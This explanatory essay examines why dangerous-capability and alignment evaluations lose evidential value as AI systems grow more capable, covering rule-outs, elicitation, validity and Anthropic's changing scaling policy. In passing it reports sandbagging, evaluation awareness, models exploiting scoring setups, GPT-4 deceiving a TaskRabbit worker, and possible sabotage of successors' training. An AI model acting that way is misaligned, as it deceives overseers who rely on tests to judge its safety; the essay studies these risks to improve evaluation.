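# When AI Safety Evaluations Stop Being Informative as Systems Become More Capable

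## What does a safety evaluation tell us, and when does it stop?

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can do dangerous things, or whether it behaves as its developer intends. Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI run these tests before they release a new model. They publish the results in a system card, a document that describes the model's tests, safeguards and risks at release. The results inform decisions such as whether to release a model, which users may have it without restrictions, and how heavily to guard it against theft.

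Researchers design a test around the systems available at the time, and usually choose tasks that those systems mostly fail. Later systems succeed at more of them. Eventually the test may become an outgrown evaluation, meaning that even an accurate score makes no difference to a careful reader's estimate of the danger the test was meant to measure.

### The main terms

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a system can do something that could cause severe harm, whether or not it would. In a capture-the-flag challenge, for example, researchers give a model a command line and see whether it can break into a deliberately insecure practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A model passes by doing the dangerous thing, so a pass is the worrying outcome.

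An alignment evaluation tests how a system tends to behave. In a simple version, called a honeypot, researchers set up a situation in which the system could do harm, apparently without being noticed, and record what it does.

Dangerous-capability evaluations start from a threat model, which describes who or what causes a harm, the steps involved, and what the AI system contributes. In one common threat model, a person with an undergraduate science degree tries to make a known biological weapon, and the AI system supplies the planning and laboratory advice the person lacks. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer has said stronger safeguards are necessary. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), Anthropic sets the threshold for this threat model at the point where a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and deploy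 weapons with catastrophic potential.

Nobody can lawfully or safely run that scenario in full. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes a common substitute. Experts identify a bottleneck, a step that most would-be attackers cannot manage, and evaluators test whether the model gets a novice past it. If novices with the model still perform well below expert level at troubleshooting virology experiments, the developer may conclude that the bottleneck holds. A conclusion from test results that a system is below a capability threshold is called a rule-out. This one depends on the assumption that people well short of expert skill do not pose enough risk to matter. An uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system, comes closer to the real scenario but takes far more time and money.

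A rule-out can fail without anyone showing that the model is over the threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 it switched on stronger protections as a precaution, because, in a passage that Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes, "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". (ASL-3 is the company's name for that tier of risk and the safeguards that go with it.)

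All of these results depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that evaluators use to bring out a system's best performance. For example, Anthropic ran several of its biology tests on an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards. The ordinary version sometimes refused to answer, and a refusal can look like inability in the scores.

### Origins in 2023 and 2024

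Researchers tested language models for bias, falsehood and abusive language for years before they began testing for catastrophic risks. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argued for the newer kind of test and divided it into dangerous-capability and alignment evaluations. It defined extreme risks as harms on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It listed nine capabilities to look for, including hacking, manipulation, help with weapons, and self-proliferation, which covers the ability to escape the developer's computers, earn money and run copies of itself.

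They also suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its own aims go wrong. Under this rule, it makes sense to test capability first, because if a model cannot cause the harm, the developer doesn't need to establish whether it would.

The evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had already tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. During the GPT-4 tests, the team used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on the errands site TaskRabbit. Google's technical report *Gemini* (2023) gives results from a fuller set of tests. The Gemini models solved entry-level hacking challenges but struggled with those that required longer exploration and planning. Agents built on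 them were not close to succeeding at most of the self-proliferation tasks. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind described this kind of testing at length in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024).

Meanwhile, the largest developers were writing safety frameworks that set capability thresholds and attached safeguards to them. They then used low scores to argue for release. Lawrence Chan of METR, formerly the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, described this reliance on low scores in *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an early 2025 article in Transformer. In the same article, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, another safety group, predicted that such "inability arguments" would fail within a year.

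He was about right on biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Shevlane and colleagues had anticipated this problem in 2023 and asked for tests with a wide range of difficulty, so that the set would still be useful for later, more capable models.

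### Why success and failure are unequal evidence

If a system completes a task, it can do that task. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call this a lower bound on capability, and it is the firmest conclusion an evaluation can support. A model that correctly answers 60% of a set of security questions will probably answer about 60% of further questions from the same set, but that score may not predict how well it would carry out a real attack, which involves different tasks.

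Failure is weaker evidence, because the testers may not have elicited everything the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart cite a set of hacking tests called CyberSecEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error in software. When another team connected the same model to better tools, it exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

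They think this problem can be solved in principle for misuse by people. Evaluators only need to be better than attackers at drawing out what a model can do, and they have an advantage because they can use versions without safety training and retrain the model on the dangerous task. They lose most of this advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

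A system acting on its own aims is harder to evaluate, because it might use abilities that no evaluator managed to elicit, or fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Retraining may reveal a concealed skill if people can supply examples of success to train on, but it helps little with a skill that no human has. More generally, Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that no test of behaviour can distinguish a system from a weaker one that it imitates exactly. Honeypots can reveal a problem when a system misbehaves, but they have a similar limit, because a system that behaves well may simply have recognised the trap.

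Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on what a system can do. This is correct if a bound means proof, but some failures can still be useful evidence. *Safety Cases* (2024), a study of how developers might argue that a system is safe, rates inability arguments as potentially strong if the developer shows a large margin between what the model can do and what the harm requires. Its example of a model unlikely to cause a catastrophe is GPT-2, a much weaker predecessor of GPT-4. The jump from 5% to 100% gives some idea of how large the margin has to be.

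The same study also rates inability arguments as weak on how well they will hold up over time. A system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities, and an evaluation could then no longer show that it lacks them.

### Putting a number on informativeness

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes it possible to say how much a result is worth. Let "dangerous" mean that a model is over the capability threshold, and "safe" that it is below. Then:

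P(dangerous | result) = P(result | dangerous) × P(dangerous) ÷ [P(result | dangerous) × P(dangerous) + P(result | safe) × P(safe)]

The vertical bar means "given". How much a result changes the probability that a model is dangerous depends on how often dangerous models produce that result compared with safe ones. If both produce it equally often, the probability stays the same.

In an invented example, a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before the test. Among early models, 5% of the dangerous ones and 90% of the safe ones would fail. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe, so 5 dangerous models and 810 safe ones fail. A model that fails therefore has a 5 in 815 chance of being dangerous, or about 0.6%.

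Some years later, developers give the same test to 1,000 much more capable models, 100 of which are dangerous. Now 99% of the dangerous models pass, but so do 90% of the safe ones, which makes 99 dangerous and 810 safe models. The chance that a model that passes is dangerous is 99 in 909, or about 11%, compared with 10% before the test.

| Models | Result | Dangerous models with this result | Safe models with this result | Chance of danger, starting from 10% |
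|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Fail | 5% | 90% | 0.6% |
| Early | Pass | 95% | 10% | 51% |
| Later | Fail | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| Later | Pass | 99% | 90% | 11% |

The test questions are the same throughout, but by the later period safe models have learned to answer them. A failure would still be good news then. However, only 91 models in 1,000 would fail, so a developer who runs the test will nearly always get an uninformative result.

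The example also holds the starting probability at 10%, which makes the later models look safer than they should, because a more capable system warrants a higher starting estimate. If general progress has raised that estimate to 30%, a pass leaves it at 32%, so the reader still has reason to worry and the test no longer provides the reassurance it once did.

Poor elicitation changes the 5% figure. If the evaluators' tools were so weak that half of the dangerous early models also failed, a failure would lower the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10% to about 6%. Sandbagging changes the calculation in the same way.

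Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. If a method of attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones, its result doesn't help testers tell which kind they have. Kaur also calculates how much testers learn if 520 prompts produce no harmful output. If the worse model would misbehave once in 100 prompts and the better one once in 200, this clean result cuts the odds of having the worse model by a factor of about 14, enough to lower a 10% chance to below 1%. If the rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the same result lowers a 10% chance only to about 8%. A clean result is therefore good evidence about common misbehaviour but very weak evidence about rare misbehaviour. The calculation treats the prompts as roughly independent trials, an assumption that would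 fail if the model behaved differently when tested.

### Three ways to lose information

A developer that uses a test to rule out a dangerous capability chooses a threshold in advance and treats scores below it as reassuring. Once a model scores above the threshold, the test can no longer rule out the capability, even if much of the scale is unused. Suppose a test has 100 tasks and a threshold of 50, and one model completes 20 tasks while its successor completes 55. The test can still rank models and track their progress, since 45 tasks remain, but it cannot rule out the capability in the successor. The same can happen with real tests. Transformer reports that human experts with internet access scored about 79% on a set of questions about faulty laboratory instructions, so a model could pass a threshold based on expert performance with about a fifth of the marks still unearned.

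Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) that the model had roughly reached the company's preset rule-out levels on tests of autonomous work. The threshold itself was much higher: the ability to fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The tests were early proxies and easier than that job, so reaching the rule-out levels did not show that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic concluded that it had not, based on the company's own judgement and a survey of 18 employees who used the model heavily, none of whom thought it could do the job.

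Easy proxies are cautious by design, so models outgrow them early. A developer can set the threshold higher, which lets the test rule out the dangerous ability for longer but leaves a smaller margin for error. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that this margin is dependable in any case. These proxies give warning only if the easier ability appears well before the dangerous one, and the two might appear together, or both might appear between one round of testing and the next.

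Saturation is a different condition, in which the best systems score so close together near the top that the test no longer separates them. Two models that score 97% and 98% may still differ greatly on harder work. Developers then lose both the rule-out and the ability to compare models. The comparison matters because, as the Frontier Model Forum explains, one easy way to clear a new model is to show that it is weaker than an earlier one already judged safe enough. New and harder tasks can restore the comparison for a while.

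A test can also stop tracking the danger at any score. Sometimes the score no longer reflects the ability being tested. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 had probably memorised some answers from a mathematics competition used to test it. On one problem, the model derived two numbers that add up to 60,671 but gave their sum as 237, the official answer. In other cases the danger changes, because attackers face a new obstacle or a system can cause the same harm in a way the test doesn't cover.

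In alignment evaluations, the problem is often evaluation awareness, a system's recognition that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A model that behaves well because it has detected the test will score well whether or not it would behave well elsewhere, and adding harder scenarios of the same recognisable kind will not change that.

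## What does a test assume about how general the system is?

A score records how a system performed on a particular set of tasks. A developer who reads it as evidence about danger also assumes something about the system's generality, meaning the range of tasks it performs well, the settings in which it can do so, and the routes it can take to a goal. That assumption may be sound for one model and wrong for a more general successor with the same score.

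### Validity belongs to the conclusion

Psychologists and educational testers have worked on this problem since the 1950s. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score reflects the ability or tendency testers want to measure. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, two of the field's leading theorists, held that validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from test scores, not of the test itself. A written driving exam, for example, may be good evidence that a person knows the road signs but poor evidence that they can park.

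*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies Kane's approach to machine learning. Someone using a score first states the conclusion they want to draw from it and lists the conditions under which that conclusion would follow. They then gather evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Kane compares such an argument to a bridge with several spans, because the conclusion can fail if one condition does, even if the others hold.

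Suppose a hacking test consists of 40 practice challenges. The scoring step turns what the model did into a mark, and it fails if the marking program passes a model that came across the answer in a stray file. Generalisation is the step from performance on the 40 challenges to performance on others of the same kind. It requires that the model has not trained on the challenges and that they are a fair and large enough sample. Extrapolation is the step from practice challenges to attacks on real networks. Another thousand practice challenges would strengthen generalisation but not extrapolation, which needs evidence from other tests and more realistic settings. Freiesleben and Zezulka also include a decision step, in which the developer acts on the result and has to consider the consequences of being wrong.

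### Validating a test for each kind of system

Two systems can reach the same score in different ways. Schmon therefore argues in *Measuring the Ruler* (2026) that researchers need to validate a benchmark together with the system that takes it. A benchmark may support a claim about reasoning for one system but not for another that was trained differently. On this view, when scores bunch near the top, researchers need to do more than write harder questions, because the bunching is also evidence about whether the scores still reflect the ability being tested.

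Schmon illustrates the argument with three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems in words) and HumanEval (short programming exercises). If one model has been trained on thousands of problems like those in GSM8K and another has not, both may score 90%, but only the second model's score is good evidence that it could handle an unfamiliar problem. A model trained on many published solutions to short exercises could do well on HumanEval and still be unable to maintain a large program. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, count 1,763 MMLU questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so extra training in law could raise a model's average score above that of another model that is much better at chemistry.

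Schmon proposes that benchmark papers include a Validity Transfer Report, a short statement of the assumptions behind such conclusions. A strict requirement to validate every pairing of benchmark and system would be hard to meet, because developers release new models every few months and somebody would have to decide which of them count as a new kind of system. Sühr and colleagues leave open the related question of what population a sample of models should represent, and many of the roughly 4,500 models on one public leaderboard derive from a few common ancestors. A developer could reasonably reuse an old validation for a minor update, but that is harder to defend after a change in the training method or in the tools that the model can use.

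### How often designers check

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how often benchmark designers supply evidence of validity. The review started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for benchmarks of language models left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened these down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then selected the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers answered 21 questions about each paper, covering the ability tested, the tasks, the scoring and the designers' claims.

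About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The reviewers cite "harmlessness" as a typical example from alignment testing. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and about 12% took all their questions from readily available data. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. About 31% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, which is the kind of evidence needed for extrapolation.

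These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently read a random sample of 46 papers and agreed moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out the private tests that developers run before release, which could be better or worse.

*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found a similar weakness. 170 tested only for risks the designers had specified in advance, and two searched for behaviour nobody had foreseen. Only 72 stated which risks they left out. A fixed list of risks may be nearly complete for a system that does one job, but is much less likely to be complete for one that can attempt almost anything a person can do on a computer.

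### Assumptions that generality can break

Using a test to rule out a harm usually means assuming that the tested step is the only route to it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that failure on a proxy task is reassuring only if nobody could cause the harm without succeeding at that task. As with elicitation, they think developers might be able to justify this assumption for misuse by people, but they see no clear way to do so for a system acting on its own, which might find a route that no human has considered. The assumption can also fail when the other route is familiar. For example, a test of whether a model can exploit memory errors doesn't show whether it can get into a network by persuading an employee to hand over a password.

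In the previous section's invented example, failing the test cut the chance that a model was dangerous from 10% to 0.6%, because only 5% of dangerous models failed, compared with 90% of safe ones. Suppose that 30% of the dangerous models can cause the harm by another route, and that these fail the test as often as safe models do. Now 30.5% of dangerous models fail, and a model that fails has a 3.6% chance of being dangerous, about six times as high as before. Each new skill a model acquires may open another route and raise that 30%. But some steps are hard to avoid. Anyone who wants to use a physical weapon has to obtain the materials, so it is safer to rule out danger because a model fails at that step than because it fails at a particular laboratory technique.

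Tests borrowed from human education also assume that abilities occur together as they do in people. A lawyer who passes the bar exam can usually be trusted not to invent court cases, although the exam doesn't test for this. Language models have also passed the bar exam, but Sühr and colleagues describe three lawyers whom a Wyoming judge sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had made up. Bean and colleagues give an example from mathematics. The AIME, an American school competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers, which have been difficult for language models.

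The bundles can also falsely reassure evaluators. A model may fail a simple task that every human expert can do and still manage the expert part of the job, particularly if a person or another program does the simple task for it. An evaluator who stops testing after the simple task would then underestimate the model.

A more basic problem with attitude questionnaires is that a model's answers can depend on the order of the options. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gave models human tests of sexism, racism and morality, then reversed the answer options. On one racism scale, Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, gave consistent answers only 28% of the time. Larger models may be more consistent, but a developer would have to show that before using such a questionnaire as an alignment evaluation.

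Developers commonly test biology, chemistry and hacking separately and set a threshold for each, which works best if causing harm requires skill in only one subject. But a harm might require some technical knowledge, some programming and some skill at persuading a supplier. A person below expert level in all three would probably struggle to combine them, but a general system might manage even if it scores below every threshold. Ability in one field can also make up for a lack of knowledge in another. For example, a model that knows little biology might compensate by being very good at finding and applying research papers.

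Most tests are also much shorter than the work that would cause harm, and short tasks can be a poor guide to long ones. If a model gets each step of a 100-step job right 95% of the time, independently, it will complete the whole job 0.6% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will complete the job 90% of the time. A test of single steps would show only the small difference between 95% and 99.9%. The calculation doesn't hold if the model can notice and repair its own mistakes. A model with a modest score on single steps could then finish long jobs quite reliably, and a test of single steps would not detect that ability.

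Finally, the developer has to assume that the system isn't modelling the test itself. The generalisation step requires the model to be independent of the test questions, so evaluators usually check whether the questions leaked into the training data. But a general system can also lose that independence during the test, by working out how the evaluators will score it. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, mentions a METR report in which models exploited the scoring setup or the visible test cases instead of doing the task. The assumption also fails when a model recognises that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness.

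### The same score in two generations

Psychometricians, who study mental measurement, have a precise condition for comparing scores between groups. They call it measurement invariance, and it means that the same score indicates the same thing in both groups. Sühr and colleagues give the standard definition, which William Meredith published in 1993:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

X is the score, ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the true ability, y is any particular level of that ability, g is the group and F is the distribution of scores. If the equation holds, knowing a test taker's group does not help predict their score among test takers of equal ability. Testers normally apply the equation to groups of people, such as native and non-native speakers, but the groups could also be two generations of AI models.

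A simple version of the relationship is:

score = α + λ × ability + random error

Here λ determines how strongly the score responds to ability, and α raises or lowers every score by the same amount. Suppose α is 0 and λ is 1 for an older generation, so that a score of 45 indicates an ability of 45. The developer regards an ability of 50 as dangerous and sets the threshold at a score of 50. In the next generation, safety training causes models to refuse some questions, which lowers α to −20. A new model that scores 45 then has an ability of 65, and the developer clears it by mistake. If instead the new models had memorised some answers, α might be +20, and a model with an ability of 35 would score 55 and set off a false alarm. If λ fell to 0.5, a 10-point rise in ability would add only 5 points to the score, so the developer could easily miss it.

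Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot assume invariance between language models, because developers train them to different degrees on different data. To check for invariance, researchers compare equally able models from two groups and look for differential item functioning, meaning questions that one group answers correctly more often. It is hard to establish that the models are equally able. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) explains that it did not use the classical form of this method on translated benchmarks because the language of a test changes a model's overall performance, which leaves no clear common ability on which to match models. Comparing model generations poses a similar problem, because nearly all the new models may be stronger than nearly all the old ones, leaving few equally able pairs.

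An apparent failure of invariance may also come from matching models on the wrong ability. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of the methods, warns that group differences can appear when a test draws on several abilities and researchers match on only one. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) describes an audit of a benchmark that measures whether models refuse harmful requests, and this seems to have happened there. Many questions appeared to favour either OpenAI's or Anthropic's models when the researchers used a single overall score. When they scored standard, contextual and copyright requests separately, only one or two such questions remained, depending on the statistical test. The single score could still be misleading, since two developers' models with the same total could differ in what they refuse.

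*CurveShift* (2026) applies the idea to generations of models. In its baseline statistical model, a single number for overall ability determines how likely a system is to solve each problem. The paper then adds a term for how much better newer "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do on hard problems than their overall ability predicts. If that term is above zero, a test made of easy and medium problems will underestimate what the newer generation can do on hard ones. Such an underestimate would be worrying in a dangerous-capability evaluation, because developers often use easier tasks as stand-ins for the dangerous one.

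### Does a common factor rescue old tests?

A serious argument against this caution is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. A single number, or common factor, can summarise much of the variation between models. It accounts for 75% of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), 79% among frontier models in *One Capability or Many?* (2026), and 90% across five older benchmarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). If one general ability underlies every score, an old test in one subject also measures everything else, and it should become more predictive as systems become more general.

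Dangerous capabilities seem to fit the pattern. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) built a general capability score from 12 ordinary benchmarks and compared it with safety benchmark scores across a few dozen models. Among chat models, knowledge relevant to biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking rose with general capability, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.88. For comparison, scores on the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82.

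The common factor is a real statistical pattern, but it is less clear that it represents one ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed 4,395 models on 19 groups of reasoning tasks. A conventional analysis found one factor that explained 72% of the shared variation. Kearns argues that this factor is mostly a stand-in for model size, because size alone accounted for nearly half of its variation. When an alternative analysis included size and allowed scores to follow an S-shaped curve, it found three factors in place of the dominant one, explaining 41%, 36% and 14%.

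However, size may not be the reason for the split. When Kearns used the curve without including size, the result was almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The single factor may therefore come partly from fitting straight lines to scores that flatten out near the bottom and top of the scale. But in *One Capability or Many?*, a similar adjustment increased the common factor's share. The two samples differ greatly, and the number of abilities remains uncertain. Showing that the factor is only size would not help the critics much, because if size improves every ability together, an old test of one ability could still predict the others.

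The better objection is that abilities improve at different stages as models grow. In Kearns's analysis, simple counting and parsing improved first, followed by tasks that need several steps of reasoning. The ability to keep track of a changing situation appeared mostly in the largest models. For each group of tasks, Kearns also estimated the models' abilities from the other 18 groups, fitted their relationship to the group's scores on the lowest 80%, and tried to predict the top 20%.

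For 13 of the 19 groups, his own method was more accurate for the top scorers than for the others. But on a few groups it was much less accurate for the top scorers. The average squared error rose from 1.7 to 5.9 on puzzles about when someone could have done something, given an account of their day, and from 0.7 to 1.2 on puzzles about following objects as people swap them. Kearns gives these two groups as examples of the late-arriving ability. The result shows that a strong common factor can coexist with poor predictions about the newest abilities of the strongest models, which matter most for a rule-out. It doesn't show that dangerous abilities arrive late, because all 19 groups consist of fairly artificial reasoning puzzles.

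A common factor is also better evidence about the order of models than about what any of them can do. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe the classic case, in which researchers used the original method to rebuild the test set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs for testing image recognition. The models did 11% to 14% worse but stayed in the same order. Paul, in *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities* (2026), reports the same contrast for language models. Rankings barely changed when researchers paraphrased the questions, yet scores fell from 84.6% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2 to 0.37% on its successor, ARC-AGI-3, and from 93.9% to 77.8% between two versions of SWE-bench, a test of software repair. Nobody could have predicted the new scores from the old ones, though the falls do not prove that the old scores were inflated, because the successors are deliberately different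 and harder.

To rule out a dangerous capability, a developer needs to know the model's level of ability, meaning whether it can do the dangerous thing. A developer who argues that a new model is weaker than one already judged safe enough only needs to know how the two rank, so the common factor is more useful for that argument. Even that ranking can be wrong, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *compass and certificate* lists training aimed at the benchmark, exploitation of the scoring and saturation as possible causes. Sühr and colleagues add that rankings are reliably stable only when the models have trained on the same data, which is not true of competing developers' models.

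If the common factor did explain nearly everything, a developer who already knew a model's general capability would learn almost nothing more from the old tests, such as an easy biology test. The developer would still need evidence closer to the harm itself to determine what level of general capability is dangerous.

A strong common factor also causes a problem for tests of behaviour, because their scores can rise with general capability. Ren and colleagues mainly studied this problem, and found that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined closely tracked general capability. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions and which researchers often used to measure honesty, had a correlation of 0.81 with general capability. ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, had a correlation of 0.82. A developer could raise either score simply by training a larger model, and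 then present the gain as progress on safety.

More capable models did worse, however, on two measures of what models tend to do. They were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear (a correlation of 0.67) and somewhat less resistant to jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training. Scores on an alignment evaluation that mainly rewards knowledge could therefore rise from one generation of models to the next while behaviour gets worse. Ren and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, so the particular figures may not hold today. A low correlation with capability also would not by itself make a test good.

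What a test measures can change over time. ANLI is a set of language questions that its designers chose because the best models of the day got them wrong. It may have measured something distinct from general capability in those earlier models, but by 2024 its scores had a correlation of 0.82 with general capability.

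## How do the dangers being tested for change as systems improve?

Threat-model drift occurs when a test still measures the same ability accurately but is no longer useful because the danger that matters has changed. Suppose evaluators in 2023 wrote a test of whether a model can explain published laboratory methods to a novice. Suppose also that by 2026 nearly every leading model passes, and evaluators now need to know whether a model can help an expert team invent something new, which the test doesn't measure.

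In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says the dangers being tested for change because models become more capable and because people deploy them in more settings. A third cause is that the tools available to everyone improve, which makes it less clear what a new model adds.

### New abilities and wider access

A new ability can open a new route to harm, as shown by the separate thresholds in Anthropic's policy for known and novel biological and chemical weapons. A novice trying to make a known weapon mostly lacks knowledge that experts have already published. A well-funded team trying to develop a new weapon has that knowledge but lacks the rare judgement needed to choose a workable idea. A model could give the novice the missing knowledge by summarising the literature well, but tests of that skill would reveal little about whether it could supply the judgement the team needs.

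Danger can also increase without an increase in capability. Claude Opus 4.8 is weaker overall than Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic gave only to selected partners. But Anthropic released Opus 4.8 generally, so it also had to consider whether a misaligned model might undermine research at other AI developers or distort decisions inside major governments. No capability test would have detected this change, so the developer has to keep track of who uses the model, what systems it can reach and how carefully people check its work.

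Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentaries on system cards, argues in *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* (2026) that the two additions show the list of routes was never complete.

### Measuring help against the tools of 2023

To decide whether a model "significantly helps" someone, evaluators need to choose what to compare it with. Anthropic has used 2023 as its baseline year since at least October 2024. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the policy of that date, which compares what attackers could do with full access to the model to what they could do with "2023-level online resources". It assumes they have funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the start. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives a slightly different baseline for novel weapons, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of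 April 2025 uses an earlier baseline, the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

Comparing each new model with the tools available in a fixed year shows how much danger has accumulated through small increases. In a hypothetical example, a group has a 1% chance of making a weapon with 2023 tools, and each new model adds one percentage point. After ten models the chance is 11%. A developer who compares each model only with the previous one will find ten minor increases and could miss that the chance has risen elevenfold since 2023.

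The argument for a current baseline is that it better describes the effect of a single decision. If rival models already give the group a 10% chance, withholding the tenth model prevents only the last percentage point. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis, and its policy permits it with conditions. If the company judges industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on this argument to justify going ahead, it must publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

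Both comparisons are useful, but for different purposes. A capability threshold is meant to identify dangerous models, so it needs the fixed baseline. Otherwise a model could be rated safer merely because a competitor had released an equally dangerous one.

The fixed 2023 baseline gets harder to test against over time. In a trial of whether Claude Mythos 5 helped chemists plan a novel attack, Anthropic gave the comparison group only the internet. But since 2023 the internet has changed, and the participants may have learned a good deal from AI. Both would make the model's measured contribution smaller than it would be against the 2023 baseline.

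### From safety levels to risk reports

Anthropic has published the most detailed record of how its thresholds changed. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) matched levels of capability to required safeguards, called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Evaluators therefore had to give a yes-or-no answer on whether each model had reached that level, which is why rule-outs became so important.

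Anthropic's policy began to move away from fixed tests in October 2024, when it stopped specifying evaluations in advance and instead required an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic explained that predefined tests might miss new risks or be much easier than the real danger, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

The same revision relaxed what was required when a model reached one of the original thresholds, the ability to replicate and adapt autonomously. Previously the model needed stronger safeguards, but now it needed only more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic wrote that it had chosen this threshold to have one in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer believed this level of ability required the stronger safeguards.

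Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) completely rewrote the earlier policy and took effect in February. The company must still state whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold, but every three to six months it also publishes a Risk Report, which considers capabilities, threat models and safeguards together and estimates the overall risk from its models. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

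In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the policy change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions, and describes flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. A commenter in the discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that if Anthropic had always meant its commitments to depend on what other companies did, it could have written that into the policy.

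This complaint is mainly about what happens after a model crosses a threshold, not whether the threshold describes the right danger. The rewrite improves evaluation in that the company's argument no longer depends entirely on one low score, but it also gives outsiders fewer fixed standards for checking the company's conclusion. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the first under the new policy, the company acknowledged that its assessments of capability "increasingly rely on subjective judgments".

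### From automating a job to sabotage

Version 3.0 also replaced AI R&D-4, Anthropic's name for the entry-level researcher threshold. Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly reached that threshold's rule-out levels. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) judged that the next model, Opus 4.6, was still below the threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult".

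Its replacement, "high-stakes sabotage opportunities", applies when people rely heavily on a system that has extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to pursue goals on its own and conceal what it is doing. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Anthropic expected this to apply first to systems used inside AI companies, where they might interfere with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety.

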